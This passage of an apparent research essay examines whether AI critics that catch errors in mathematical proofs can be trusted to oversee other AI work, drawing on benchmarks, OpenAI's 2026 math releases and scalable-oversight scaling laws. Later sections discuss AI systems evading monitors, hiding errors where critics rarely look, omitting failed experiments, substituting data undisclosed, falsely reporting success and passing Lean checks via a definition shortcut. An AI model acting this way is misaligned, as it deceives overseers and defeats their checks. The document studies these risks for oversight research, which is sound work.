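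To stop the collapse, Yang and colleagues had a second model look for repetition, irrelevant text and hasty conclusions, and withheld the reward when it found any. They told this model to ignore the mathematics. Unlike DeepSeek's meta-verifier, which checks whether an objection is real, Proof-RM's second model would accept a fluent, irrelevant objection to a flawed proof. The largest version of the critic reached 82.4% accuracy on proofs that people had labelled, up from 72.5% before training. They also used a smaller version to choose among competing proofs, but did not train a prover with it, so the experiment does not show which of the critic's errors a prover would learn.

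The results for DeepSeekMath-V2 are encouraging but limited. It outperformed GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every branch of mathematics on a set of 91 competition-style problems. But its own final critic decided these results by vote, and the model had been trained to score well with versions of the same critic. Mathematicians graded its best proofs for 24 problems from three competitions and found 20 fully correct. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90.

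According to Shao and colleagues, the solutions to the fully solved problems passed all 64 readings, and the prover typically identified the real faults in its other solutions. This is good evidence that training did not fill its competition proofs with hidden errors. But even if every proof that passed was correct, 20 correct proofs would be compatible with a failure rate of almost 14%. A stronger test would have experts grade random samples of approved proofs at several stages of training, to see whether the critic's approval becomes less reliable.

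### Answers to the wrong question

In December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. The system returned 212 candidate solutions. Mathematicians could mark 200 of these as right or wrong, and the other 12 were too ambiguous to mark.

| Result | Solutions | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
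| Correct, but for an unintended reading of the problem | 50 | 25% |
| Correct and addressing the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

So more than two-thirds of the graded solutions that Aletheia's critic had approved were seriously wrong. The system did far better on olympiad-level problems, where it answered 29 of 30 with 98.3% accuracy. On a set of doctoral-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60%, with accuracy above 82%. The weaker underlying model in the Erdős run explains part of the difference. The base rate could explain much of the rest, since in the earlier example the share of approved solutions that were correct fell from 98.8% to 32% even though the filter was no worse.

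The counts also cap the critic's recall at 78%. Aletheia returned nothing for 488 problems. Even if the critic had correctly rejected a flawed solution to each, it would have caught only 488 of 625 flawed solutions. Its true recall could be much lower, because the system may have failed to write a solution to some of these problems, or the critic may have rejected correct ones.

The 50 solutions to unintended questions expose another weakness. A critic that only looks for invalid steps will not flag a valid proof that answers the wrong question. For example, suppose a problem asks for infinitely many whole-number solutions of x³ + y³ = z³ + w³. Setting x = z and y = w is a valid answer, but anyone who poses this problem wants solutions in which the two sides use different cubes. Formal proof has the same limitation if the encoded statement leaves out that condition.

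Feng and colleagues found that when a problem was ambiguous, the model tended to choose the reading easiest to answer, even if an expert would immediately see that nobody meant it. They compare this to models exploiting flaws in a reward. It could also be ordinary carelessness, since some of the database's wording was loose. In either case, a loop that stops at the first approved solution will favour easy readings.

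Citation errors changed in a similar way. Without web access, a model cited a nonexistent paper to support a claim about knots. Models trained to use search tools rarely invented papers but still misquoted real ones. One attributed a "classical result" to a 1976 paper by Galambos that does not contain it. A critic that checks only whether the cited paper exists would miss this error.

Of Aletheia's 13 solutions to the intended problems, five identified an answer already in the literature, and four turned out to repeat earlier solutions. The other four were new, but two of them were partial. Feng and colleagues judged that none of the four would make a research paper on its own.

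### OpenAI's August and October releases

According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a model found the arguments for the ten results announced in August 2026, people used the same model to write them up as manuscripts, and the model then formalised each argument in Lean. Because the manuscripts came first, they may contain slips that do not appear in the Lean code.

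A note from the same month points out a reversed condition in the chapter on quantum parallel repetition. Researchers in this area study games in which two players who cannot communicate answer a referee's questions, and how quickly the players' chance of winning every game falls when they play many at once. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen recalls proving in 2016 that this chance falls at a polynomial rate, which left open whether it falls exponentially.

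A reversed inequality can be a misprint or a fatal error. Suppose an argument needs 1/n < ε and the manuscript has 1/n > ε. If every later line uses 1/n < ε, the author can correct the symbol. If a later line relies on the inequality as printed, the argument fails there. A valid Lean proof of the theorem would not show whether the manuscript contains a misprint or a fatal error. Naik and colleagues observed that AI critics tend to silently repair a proof and then judge the repaired version, so they could easily miss the reversed inequality.

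The October release was much larger. OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts on 372 of them, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Most results came from one prompt to one agent, as Dent reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, puts the average computation per result at the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. It does not describe what filter, if any, the drafts had to pass.

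A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. According to Retraction Watch, a sign error invalidated the argument in one of them, along with a construction that the other two relied on. By 10 October, 14 other proofs had needed repairs. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) calls this normal for research at this level.

The three withdrawals are 0.4% of the manuscripts, but they include only errors that came to light within a day, so comparing them with the 1.5% of recent preprints in which MathArena found major errors is of little use. The three failures were not independent, and other manuscripts in the release also rely on one another. For example, the solution to Hilbert's tenth problem for the rational numbers, which asks whether an algorithm can decide if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions, uses two other new results from the release. If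 each of these three results had an independent 95% chance of being right, the whole argument would have an 86% chance.

Reports differ on how much of the release had Lean proofs, mainly because some count manuscripts and others count results. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) reported Lean proofs for 162 of the 722 manuscripts, or 22%, on 8 October. Two days later, Leech and colleagues reported them for 42% of the 372 results, or about 156. At that point, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

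OpenAI kept adding Lean code. The Xena blog gave a figure of 290 in mid-November. If the blog counted results the same way OpenAI did, 78% of the results had Lean code by then, and about 68% had code that at least stated the main theorem.

The results without Lean proofs are the least certain. OpenAI warned that some of them may contain errors, according to *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026). Earlier that year, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that its attempts at ten research problems were hard to verify without expert review.

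Estimating how many of these results are wrong would require specialists to read a random sample, because withdrawals and repairs depend on who happened to read which paper. On Leech and colleagues' figures, about 216 results had no Lean proof in October. If specialists had read 60 of these at random and found no fatal error, as many as nine of the 216 could still plausibly have been wrong.

Anyone evaluating the process that selected the results would also need a sample of the roughly 3,600 problems for which OpenAI published nothing. These may include problems with correct proofs that someone discarded, or problems on which the model stopped without producing a proof. Without such a sample, nobody can calculate the false alarm rate or recall of whatever selection OpenAI used.

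### Counterexamples and proofs

If AI's successes were mostly counterexamples, checking them might be easier than these figures suggest. Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician and Fields medallist, observed in August 2026 that almost all of the most celebrated results by language models were counterexamples, according to The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*. His examples include a disproof of the Jacobian conjecture and two of OpenAI's ten August results. One is the first known non-sofic group, a group that finite groups of permutations cannot approximate. The other is a lower bound in Ramsey theory, which studies patterns that must appear in any large enough structure.

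Gowers wrote that models can find proofs of difficult statements, but that the strongest statements they had proved did not match the strongest they had disproved. He listed eight ways in which mathematicians look for examples. Several of them, such as trying standard objects or choosing one at random, suit a searcher who knows a great deal and can make many attempts. Finding a long proof also requires a sense of which approaches to abandon, and models may struggle to learn this from published papers, which leave out the dead ends.

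He also describes giving a model an open problem and often getting back a claimed reduction to a narrower question. This can happen five times without any obvious progress. A critic that checks only whether each reduction is valid might approve all five.

Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the 372 results in the October release, or 21%, so counterexamples do not dominate it. This does not contradict Gowers, who was comparing the strongest results of each kind, but the release also includes strong proofs. One of them shows that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, and it has a Lean proof whose statement is only nine lines long. In November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis itself, which implies this result. It is now hard to argue that AI's strongest proofs are weaker than its strongest disproofs.

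The 21% also does not show whether models are better at finding counterexamples, because that depends on how many of the 4,000 conjectures were false. If 400 were false, the model refuted 78 of them (about 20%) and settled 294 of the other 3,600 (8%). If 1,200 were false, it refuted only 6.5% of them and settled 10.5% of the rest. Nobody knows how many were false, since most of these problems are still open.

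Media coverage may also exaggerate the pattern. Mathematicians confirmed the Jacobian counterexample overnight, but specialists could take months to check a 200-page proof without a Lean version, and newspapers may have lost interest by then. The best-known results would then overrepresent counterexamples, even if models found proofs just as readily.

Some counterexamples, including the non-sofic group, also need their own proofs, as the groups in the Connes dispute did. An overseer deciding how much review a result needs would learn more from the length and difficulty of the argument she has to check than from whether the result is labelled a counterexample.

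## Whether skill at finding mathematical errors carries over to other work

A critic's mathematical record helps the research manager only if it predicts how well the critic will check her sixty-page report. She will never learn whether every flag on that report is correct, but researchers can test whether the record predicts performance in fields where the correct answers become known. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI, points out that people who use a benchmark score rarely care about its particular questions. They read the score as evidence of a hidden property, here skill at finding faults in reasoning.

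### How to test for transfer

Researchers can test directly whether the skill carries over by taking a field that has a verifier and hiding the verifier. Suppose they have 400 programs and a complete set of tests for each.

1. They score several critics on labelled proofs, recording each one's recall, false alarm rate and calibration.
2. Using only these scores and an estimate of how many programs are faulty, they write down how they expect the critics to rank on the programs and how likely each flag is to be right.
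3. Overseers who cannot run the tests decide whether to accept each program. Half of them see a critic's report and half do not.
4. The researchers run the tests and compare the results with the predictions and the overseers' decisions.

Researchers must make their predictions before seeing the results, because afterward they can probably find some measure on which skill at finding mathematical errors appears to carry over.

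Some AI safety research tasks could be used to test whether the skill carries over. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) lists several that produce a number anyone can check, such as measuring how well a model resists attempts to bypass its safety training. An experimenter could hide that number until the overseer has decided. The paper also names work that is hard to score this way, such as judging whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

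A record can predict the ranking of critics and still give an overseer the wrong probabilities. Suppose critic A's flags are right 80% of the time in mathematics and critic B's 60%, but on the programs the figures are 60% and 40%. The ranking has carried over. But if an overseer assigns probability p to every flag from a critic whose flags are right at rate q, her expected Brier score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

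For critic A, p = 0.8 and q = 0.6 give a score of 0.28. She would have got a better score, 0.25, by ignoring the record and saying 50% each time. So the mathematical record would help her choose a critic but make her worse at judging that critic's flags.

The test also needs enough critics, because three will fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six, while five will do so only one time in 120. Even a perfect match may show only that newer and larger models are better at everything, in which case the mathematical score predicts no better than a model's general reputation. Researchers could check this by comparing critics with similar general ability but different mathematical scores.

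### Fields ordered by how the truth arrives

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks the checks available to AI systems that do research. Formal verifiers are at the top, followed by executable tests and physical experiments. Human judgement and a model's own opinion are near the bottom. A simpler ranking with four levels is enough here.

| Kind of work | How the truth arrives | What can go wrong |
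|---|---|---|
| Proofs | A proof checker accepts or rejects the proof | The encoded statement may not be the intended one |
| Code with tests | The program passes or fails | The tests may miss a case |
| Replications and forecasts | Someone repeats the study, or the forecast date arrives | It may take years, and the repeat may have its own faults |
| Research judgement | Experts give their opinions | They may disagree, or agree and be wrong |

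Work can be harder to check than it needs to be. If nobody can repeat an experiment, for example, an overseer has to rely on opinion. Of the 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had published code, but only 38% included the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

Experts also agree less about errors in surgery and law than in programming. Cohen's kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. For the annotators that Recchia and colleagues recruited, it was 0.93 on whether a program was correct, 0.58 on whether a sentence about surgery was flawed, and between 0.51 and 0.53 on sentences about law. A critic scored against these labels will look worse in law than in programming even if it is equally good at both.

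Researchers could measure how quickly predictions based on records of finding errors in proofs get worse as the work becomes less like mathematics. If these records predict results on code well but results on replications poorly, an overseer should expect them to predict little about research judgement. That expectation would still be an extrapolation, but it would be based on data.

### The same critics in seven fields

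FindTheFlaws, the collection by Recchia and colleagues, allows a rough version of this test because the same five models, all from early 2025 or before, judged work in every field. The table shows how often each model found the same error as the experts in flawed work. The mathematics column comes from university-level questions about applying theorems, some of them in physics, engineering or finance. The code column covers arguments about whether a program works.

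| Model | Mathematics | Medicine | Surgery | Lojban | Science | Code | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 74.7% | 66.2% | 81.9% | 71.5% | 61.8% | 59.9% | 45.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.2% | 54.4% | 81.5% | 62.4% | 65.4% | 60.6% | 81.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57.9% | 36.2% | 77.3% | 55.3% | 53.4% | 53.6% | 80.1% |
| GPT-4o | 52.2% | 30.2% | 74.7% | 52.5% | 41.0% | 44.7% | 53.6% |
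| Llama 3.3 70B | 48.4% | 5.0% | 44.9% | 35.0% | 31.4% | 32.9% | 34.7% |

The models' ranking in mathematics carries over well to the other fields except law. The order is the same in medicine, surgery and Lojban (rank correlation 1). In science and code, only the top two models swap places, by less than four points (0.9). In law, o3-mini drops from first to fourth, and the correlation is 0.4.

The law result comes from only ten questions, though the models judged hundreds of sentences about them. A Claude model also decided whether each explanation matched the experts', which might favour the two Claude models. But o3-mini did badly even at deciding whether a sentence was flawed, which was scored without that judge. It marked 49% of the flawed sentences as flawed, compared with 86% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Choosing the best mathematical critic to check a contract would therefore have meant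 using one of the worst of the five models for that task.

The probabilities carry over much less well than the ranking. The next table applies Bayes' rule to o3-mini's verdicts in each field, assuming that half of the work is flawed.

| Field | Flawed work rejected | Correct work wrongly rejected | Chance of an error after a flag | Chance of an error after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 99% | 23% | 81% | 1% |
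| Code | 98% | 4% | 97% | 2% |
| Science | 96% | 45% | 68% | 7% |
| Lojban | 90% | 33% | 73% | 13% |
| Surgery | 85% | 6% | 93% | 14% |
| Medicine | 78% | 0% | 100% | 18% |
| Law | 49% | 8% | 86% | 36% |

The code row covers the programs themselves, and the 0% in medicine is based on only 62 correct answers. When o3-mini reports no error in mathematics, there is a 1% chance that one exists. An overseer who assumed the same rate in law would underestimate the chance of an error by a factor of about 26. She would also trust the model's flags too much in science and too little in code. The gap between subjects is wider still for Llama 3.3 70B, which explained 48% of the errors in mathematics and 5% of those in medicine.

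Some of this variation may have little to do with the subject. For the mathematics set, Recchia and colleagues had GPT-4 insert errors into correct solutions, then reviewed the results by hand. The flawed medical answers were GPT-4's own mistakes, on exam questions chosen because it usually got them wrong. A mistake that a model makes while trying to be right may be harder to spot than one inserted on purpose. The medical labels are also questionable, because outside clinicians whom Recchia and colleagues asked to do the task alone named the expected error only 34% of the time, about half as often as o3-mini. A better-controlled experiment would produce the errors in the same way in every field.

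Another result comes from code, where some arguments reached the right verdict about a program for a wrong reason. The best model found the fault in only 24% of these arguments, and a second human annotator found it in 26%. When the verdict was wrong, the best model explained why 61% of the time. Critics may therefore succeed partly by noticing a wrong answer and working backwards, which they could not do with a research plan because it would give them no answer to start from.

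### Errors planted in research papers

Most of the work in FindTheFlaws is short, but an overseer often has to judge a long document. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) planted errors in papers accepted at a leading machine-learning conference. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 rewrite passages so that a central claim no longer held, then filtered out trivial changes, which left 713 papers with one planted error each. Five models then read the papers and ranked the passages most likely to contain a serious error.

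GPT-5 did best, with the planted error among its top ten passages 39.1% of the time and among its top three 19.2% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst, at 19.8% and 15.7%. Xi and colleagues first tried an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but dropped it because it often reported no errors. In FindTheFlaws, the same model explained about 64% of the errors in mathematics solutions and 65% of those in science, so its skill on a page of reasoning did not carry over to a full paper.

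Two of the models tested in *FLAWS* were also tested on locating mathematical errors. On the olympiad solutions collected by Pandit and colleagues, GPT-5 identified the first wrong step in 68% of flawed solutions and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 51%. GPT-5 leads in both tests, but two models would rank the same way half the time by chance. GPT-5's drop from 68% to 39% on *FLAWS* is also hard to interpret, because an olympiad solution has about nine steps to choose from and a paper has hundreds of sentences.

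The prompt also affects how many errors a critic finds. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 machine-learning manuscripts, such as a speed-up in the abstract that contradicts the results table. Two older open models found 12.1% of them when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when also told to cross-check the claims. If an overseer tests a critic on proofs with a prompt to hunt for errors, and then asks it to "review" a report, both the type of work and the prompt have changed.

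Alharbi's models were even worse at judging overall quality. Human reviewers gave clearly rejected papers an average of 3.4 out of 10 and clearly accepted ones 6.8. Given only the text, the models gave every group between 7.0 and 7.2. Within mathematics, too, MathErrataBench found that most critics were worse at catching overclaims in prose than errors in formal results, though the best model did nearly as well on both.

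### Judging research proposals

On the lowest rung, the only available labels may be experts' opinions. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. The model has to pick the proposal that this researcher preferred.

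Baig and colleagues filtered heavily because, before the discussions, another researcher shared a given preference only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. On the final 92 pairs, they estimate agreement at 77%, based on comparing scores that could come from two different people. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

Claude Fable 5 was the most accurate of 19 models, at 60%. Someone guessing on 92 pairs would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so the best of 19 guessers could easily reach 60%. But luck does not fully explain Fable 5's result. Its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% as it used more reasoning, and from 46% to 58% in a second format where it scored one proposal at a time.

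Fable 5 also did much better on pairs of proposals that answered different questions than on pairs that answered the same question. It got 69% of the 74 different-question pairs right, which, given its overall 60%, implies that it got only about four of the 18 same-question pairs right. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. When the researchers hid the question, accuracy on the same-question pairs rose by 17 points, so part of the failure may be fixable.

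Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on TASTE, although both are among the best models on general tests of AI agents. GPT-5.6 Sol also has the second-best recall on MathErrataBench. Almost every model scored near chance on TASTE, so the results can't show whether skill in mathematics predicts the ranking. But GPT-5.6 Sol's result is evidence against assuming that a critic near the top in mathematics has useful judgement about research plans. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports a similar impression from everyday use of GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer OpenAI model: it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted.

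A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models could not search the web. I think the more serious problem is that nobody carried out the proposed studies, so a model that disagreed with the experts could have been right.

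*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) avoids this problem by scoring results. A model gets one of eight open-ended AI research problems and designs experiments, a separate coding agent runs them, and the model decides what to try next. The best of 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, needed 2.3 times less computation than the best human expert to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

The two results are compatible. In *TasteVal* the model is given a problem and learns from each experiment whether its last idea worked. In *TASTE* the model has to say which study is worth doing and gets no feedback. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar split in political science. The newest models designed better studies than a leading researcher's published ones, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

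Another kind of test compares models' research ideas with the field's later work. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), Zhong, Xu and colleagues had six models write over 90,000 proposals based on the literature available in 2025, then compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did far worse on concrete approaches. However, publications reflect what a community chose to work on, which may not have been the best choice.

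None of these tests of research judgement also scored the same models on finding mathematical errors. Adding a set of labelled proofs to each test would take little work, and would show whether a model's score on the proofs predicts its score on research judgement. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has called for oversight benchmarks that cover the broad range of tasks people will give to models.

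### Carrying a record forward to stronger models

A record can also go out of date within one field, as the systems that an overseer checks become more capable. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, model oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to catch misbehaviour, and a Houdini, which tries to get away with it. Each has an Elo rating, as chess players do. If the Guard's rating is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, the Guard wins with probability

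p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Equal ratings give 50%. A Houdini rated 400 points higher reduces the Guard's chance to 1 in 11, or 9%.

These ratings measure skill at one particular game. Engels and colleagues link them to a model's general ability g, for which they use its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers:

E(g) = E₁ if g ≤ g₁

E(g) = E₁ + α(g − g₁) if g₁ < g < g₂

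E(g) = E₂ if g ≥ g₂

A model with general ability below g₁ is too weak to play the game properly, and above g₂, more general ability doesn't improve its play. Between the two, each point of general ability adds α points of skill at the game. Guards and Houdinis each have their own slope α.

Suppose an overseer with a critic catches 90% of a model's attempts to deceive her, which by the first formula puts her side about 382 rating points ahead. The company then releases a model with 400 more points of general ability, and she keeps the same critic. If the Houdini slope is 1, the new model is 18 points ahead and she catches 47% of its attempts, but if the slope is 0, she still catches 90%. Her record against the old model is the same in both cases, so she cannot use it to predict which will happen.

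The slopes that Engels and colleagues estimated in four games differ a great deal. In a debate game, where a judge reads two opposing arguments, stronger judges did better, but stronger debaters gained almost nothing. In a game about hiding malicious code in a program, the Houdini slope was steep and the Guard slope was nearly flat. Stronger models won more often because more of their malicious code worked, not because they hid it better.

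An overseer could also upgrade in stages, using a trusted model to check a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. The whole chain works only if every step does, so Engels and colleagues multiply the probabilities:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If four independent oversight steps each succeed 90% of the time, all four succeed 66% of the time. "Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" estimates success rates for overseeing a system 400 Elo points above the first Guard, or overseer, using the best number of steps. The rates are 9.4% in a game about an AI trying to escape its developer, 10.0% for malicious code, 13.5% in the party game Mafia and 51.7% in debate. The debate figure is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by picking a side at random.

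These percentages are rough because Engels and colleagues told the models to be deceptive, tested only single steps, and assumed that the steps are independent and that the fitted lines continue. The lesson about slopes does not depend on the exact values. In mathematics, an overseer can measure how fast her critic is falling behind by rescoring it on proofs from each new model. Counterexamples and proof checkers can show whether many of the errors it flags are real, however capable the model that wrote the proof. For research plans, she would have to use a slope measured in another field, and the results from the four games give her little reason to expect the slopes to match.

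## Where mathematics differs from the AI work that needs oversight

An overseer who treats a research plan like a proof could go wrong even if a critic's skill carried over perfectly from proofs to plans. Proofs and plans differ in at least six ways that affect how useful a critic's report is.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) argues for making more AI work resemble mathematics, so that people check whether a formal statement means what they intended and Lean checks the argument. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that the most important parts of AI safety research will not fit this pattern. It distinguishes crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy tasks, which do not.

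In *Math Capabilities Could Be Differentially Good For Alignment* (2026), Beren Millidge makes a different case for mathematics, arguing that mathematical ability mainly improves theoretical understanding, which safety research needs more than most other AI research does. His argument is a reason to want AI systems that are good at mathematics, but it doesn't address whether an overseer can trust them as critics of other work.

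### Agreement about what counts as right

When two mathematicians disagree about whether a proof is valid, both expect that one of them is mistaken. But two managers who disagree about whether a safer model is worth a six-month delay may accept the same facts and have different priorities. If a critic objects that the delay isn't worth it, nobody can score that objection as right or wrong.

But most plans also contain claims that someone can check. Ding and colleagues rank the available checks in their survey, and point out that different claims in the same piece of work can have different ranks. The table applies this idea to the research manager's sixty-page report.

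| Claim in the report | Strongest check available |
|---|---|
| The formula for the margin of error is correct | A formal proof |
| The code computes that formula | Tests and a rerun |
| An earlier paper supports the method | Reading the paper |
| The higher test score means that the model is more honest | Expert judgement |
| The company should change its training | Expert judgement and a decision about priorities |

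A critic's record in mathematics is good evidence of how reliable its flags are on the formula, and perhaps on the code. Ding and colleagues warn that people often let the best-checked claim lend credibility to an unchecked interpretation. For example, a manager who sees a valid proof on page 3 might trust the recommendation on page 60 even though nobody has checked it.

Oversight can sometimes work even when people disagree about criteria. Bowkis and colleagues point out that people can reliably recognise a bus in a photograph without being able to define one, so they can supervise an AI system on that task. They worry about tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, such as deciding how much an experiment on a weak model reveals about a stronger one. Experts may agree on such a question and still be wrong.

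Miranda replies that people can express most of what they care about, including love, in mathematics. Suppose the company defines "more honest" as "scores at least five points higher on test H". The company can then use Lean to prove from the recorded scores that the new model is more honest, but anyone who doubted that test H measures honesty will still doubt it. Moving the dispute from the conclusion to the definition helps, because a definition is short enough for people to argue about, but a critic's record on proofs doesn't help them decide which definition is right.

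The Riemann proof shows that independent programs can check a formal proof that nobody has read. Marro and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic when they object that an AI-written formal proof too long to read leaves people trusting the AI they meant to evaluate. People still have to judge the statement being proved, and for a research plan, judging the statement is the hard part.

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, was more optimistic in an earlier talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. He claimed there that academic research, including alignment research, is easier to check than to produce. In *Alignment is not solved*, a later post, he reports little progress on hard fuzzy tasks despite a good deal of work in 2025, but he thinks researchers can measure progress in many areas without solving them. One of his measures is the performance gap recovered:

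PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

If a weak supervisor is 60% accurate, a strong model trained on correct answers is 90% accurate, and the same model trained only on the weak supervisor's answers is 80% accurate, then the last model has recovered two-thirds of the gap between the first two. Researchers need the correct answers to calculate any of these accuracies, so the measure works only where ground truth exists. Extrapolating from its results to tasks without ground truth raises the same problem as extrapolating from a record in mathematics.

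In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith suggests that people can evaluate experimental safety research much as they evaluate other science, but that they mostly have to evaluate conceptual research by thinking about it, which is a weaker check. He hopes that automated experimental research will produce better ways to evaluate conceptual work. On this view, the argument from mathematics holds for a plan's technical claims, is weaker for its interpretations, and does not apply to its priorities.

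### What the page leaves out

A patient reader with enough knowledge can find every step of a proof on the page or in the works it cites, but an experimental report can mislead by what it omits. Suppose an agent tests 20 useless changes to a safety filter, and each has a 5% chance of passing the statistical test. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the agent reports only one change that passed, every sentence in its report may be true, and a critic that reads only the report cannot detect the other 19 attempts.

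*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) looked for such problems in two open-source systems that carry out research from the first idea to the finished paper. It used an invented task involving sequences of coloured shapes, so that the systems could not have memorised results. Both systems tended to choose which experiments to report by their test scores, even if the training or validation results were weak. Both also sometimes replaced the data they were given with a subset or with synthetic data, and did not mention this in the papers they wrote.

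Luo and colleagues then had an AI auditor judge whether the research had such flaws. It was right 51% of the time when it saw only the paper, about the rate of random guessing, and 74% of the time when it also saw the logs and code.

The obvious remedy is to give critics the full record, and this result suggests that it works, though a quarter of the verdicts were still wrong. But developers often do not release the record, and an agent's own summary is a poor substitute. Ding and colleagues cite a summary that reported success on all eight of the agent's tasks when nobody had verified any of them.

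A code change raises a similar problem. Removing a slow security check is harmless if another part of the program repeats the check, but dangerous if nothing does. The lines the agent changed look identical in both cases, so the critic needs to see the rest of the program.

Researchers could partly test this in mathematics by withholding some of the lemmas a proof relies on and measuring how often critics notice that something is missing. But a missing lemma leaves a visible gap in the argument, while an unreported experiment may leave none. A critic's performance on complete proofs therefore applies to AI work only if the overseer has a complete record of that work, preferably from a logging system that the agent cannot edit.

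### Single errors and accumulated evidence

One invalid step breaks a proof, whereas a case for deploying a model usually rests on many pieces of evidence, so losing one may change little. The case can also be wrong even when every piece of evidence is sound.

Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten research papers that each provide evidence that a new model is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). All ten may rely on one assumption about how models behave. To illustrate how much this can matter, suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of scheming is 50% before anyone reads the papers. If the assumption is true, each experiment always gives a reassuring result for an honest model and does so half the time for a scheming one. If the assumption is false, the experiments cannot detect scheming and always give reassuring results.

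An overseer who takes the assumption for granted calculates

P(scheming) = (1/2)¹⁰ / (1 + (1/2)¹⁰) ≈ 0.1%

If the assumption has a 10% chance of being false, a scheming model would produce ten reassuring results with probability 0.9 × (1/2)¹⁰ + 0.1, or about 10.1%. The correct figure is then

P(scheming) = 0.101 / 1.101 ≈ 9.2%

The overseer's estimate is too low by a factor of more than 90. A critic could correctly find no invalid step in any of the ten papers, and her estimate would still be wrong. An eleventh paper based on the same assumption would lower the correct figure only to 9.1%.

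In other respects, weighing evidence tolerates errors better than proof does. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) imagines an AI system that writes 100 mathematics papers a day, 99 of them correct, and argues that mathematicians could not use them without checking each one. An overseer with 99 sound studies and one flawed study might still reach the right conclusion. Chen and colleagues require this kind of robustness for their protocols, and suggest that people can often create it by rephrasing a question, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

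Such repetition protects against scattered errors, but it would not have helped with the ten papers, because the false assumption affects all of them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing oversight methods lack a good way to combine uncertain judgements that depend on one another, since debate was designed for deductive arguments. They propose testing AI agents on sets of related events with known outcomes. That would be a separate testbed, and a critic that does well on proofs could do badly on it. A critic's record in mathematics is a reason to trust it when it flags an error in one paper's reasoning, but gives little reason to trust its summary of all ten.

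### Honest mistakes and deliberate ones

Mathematicians do not usually try to get errors past a referee. An AI system with goals that its developers did not intend might put errors where the critic is least likely to look. Suppose a critic finds 90% of errors in a paper's main argument and 30% of those in its appendices. If honest authors make nine-tenths of their errors in the main argument, the critic's recall is 84%. Its recall is only 30% against a system that puts every error in an appendix.

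Something similar can happen without any intention to deceive. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) had a simple automated judge pick the best of many short computer programs by their surface features, then ran the chosen programs on eight test cases. The judge's choices were better with around 500 candidates than with one. But with 2,048 candidates, they passed only 10% of the cases on average, compared with 83% when programs were chosen by running them. Large searches for proofs face the same problem.

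In a larger version of the experiment, the quality of the judge's choices levelled off instead of collapsing. Reddy M and Karmakar also tested real language models as judges. A model told to deceive the judge did not get higher scores, but picking the highest-scoring of many honest attempts still produced programs that worked far less well than their scores suggested. These are small experiments, but they support Bowkis and colleagues' concern that training AI researchers on human approval will leave mainly the errors that reviewers miss.

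AI systems are not always honest in mathematics either. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a project in which Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks without a real proof because of a shortcut in a definition. Lean's kernel worked correctly, but the definition made the tasks easier than people had intended.

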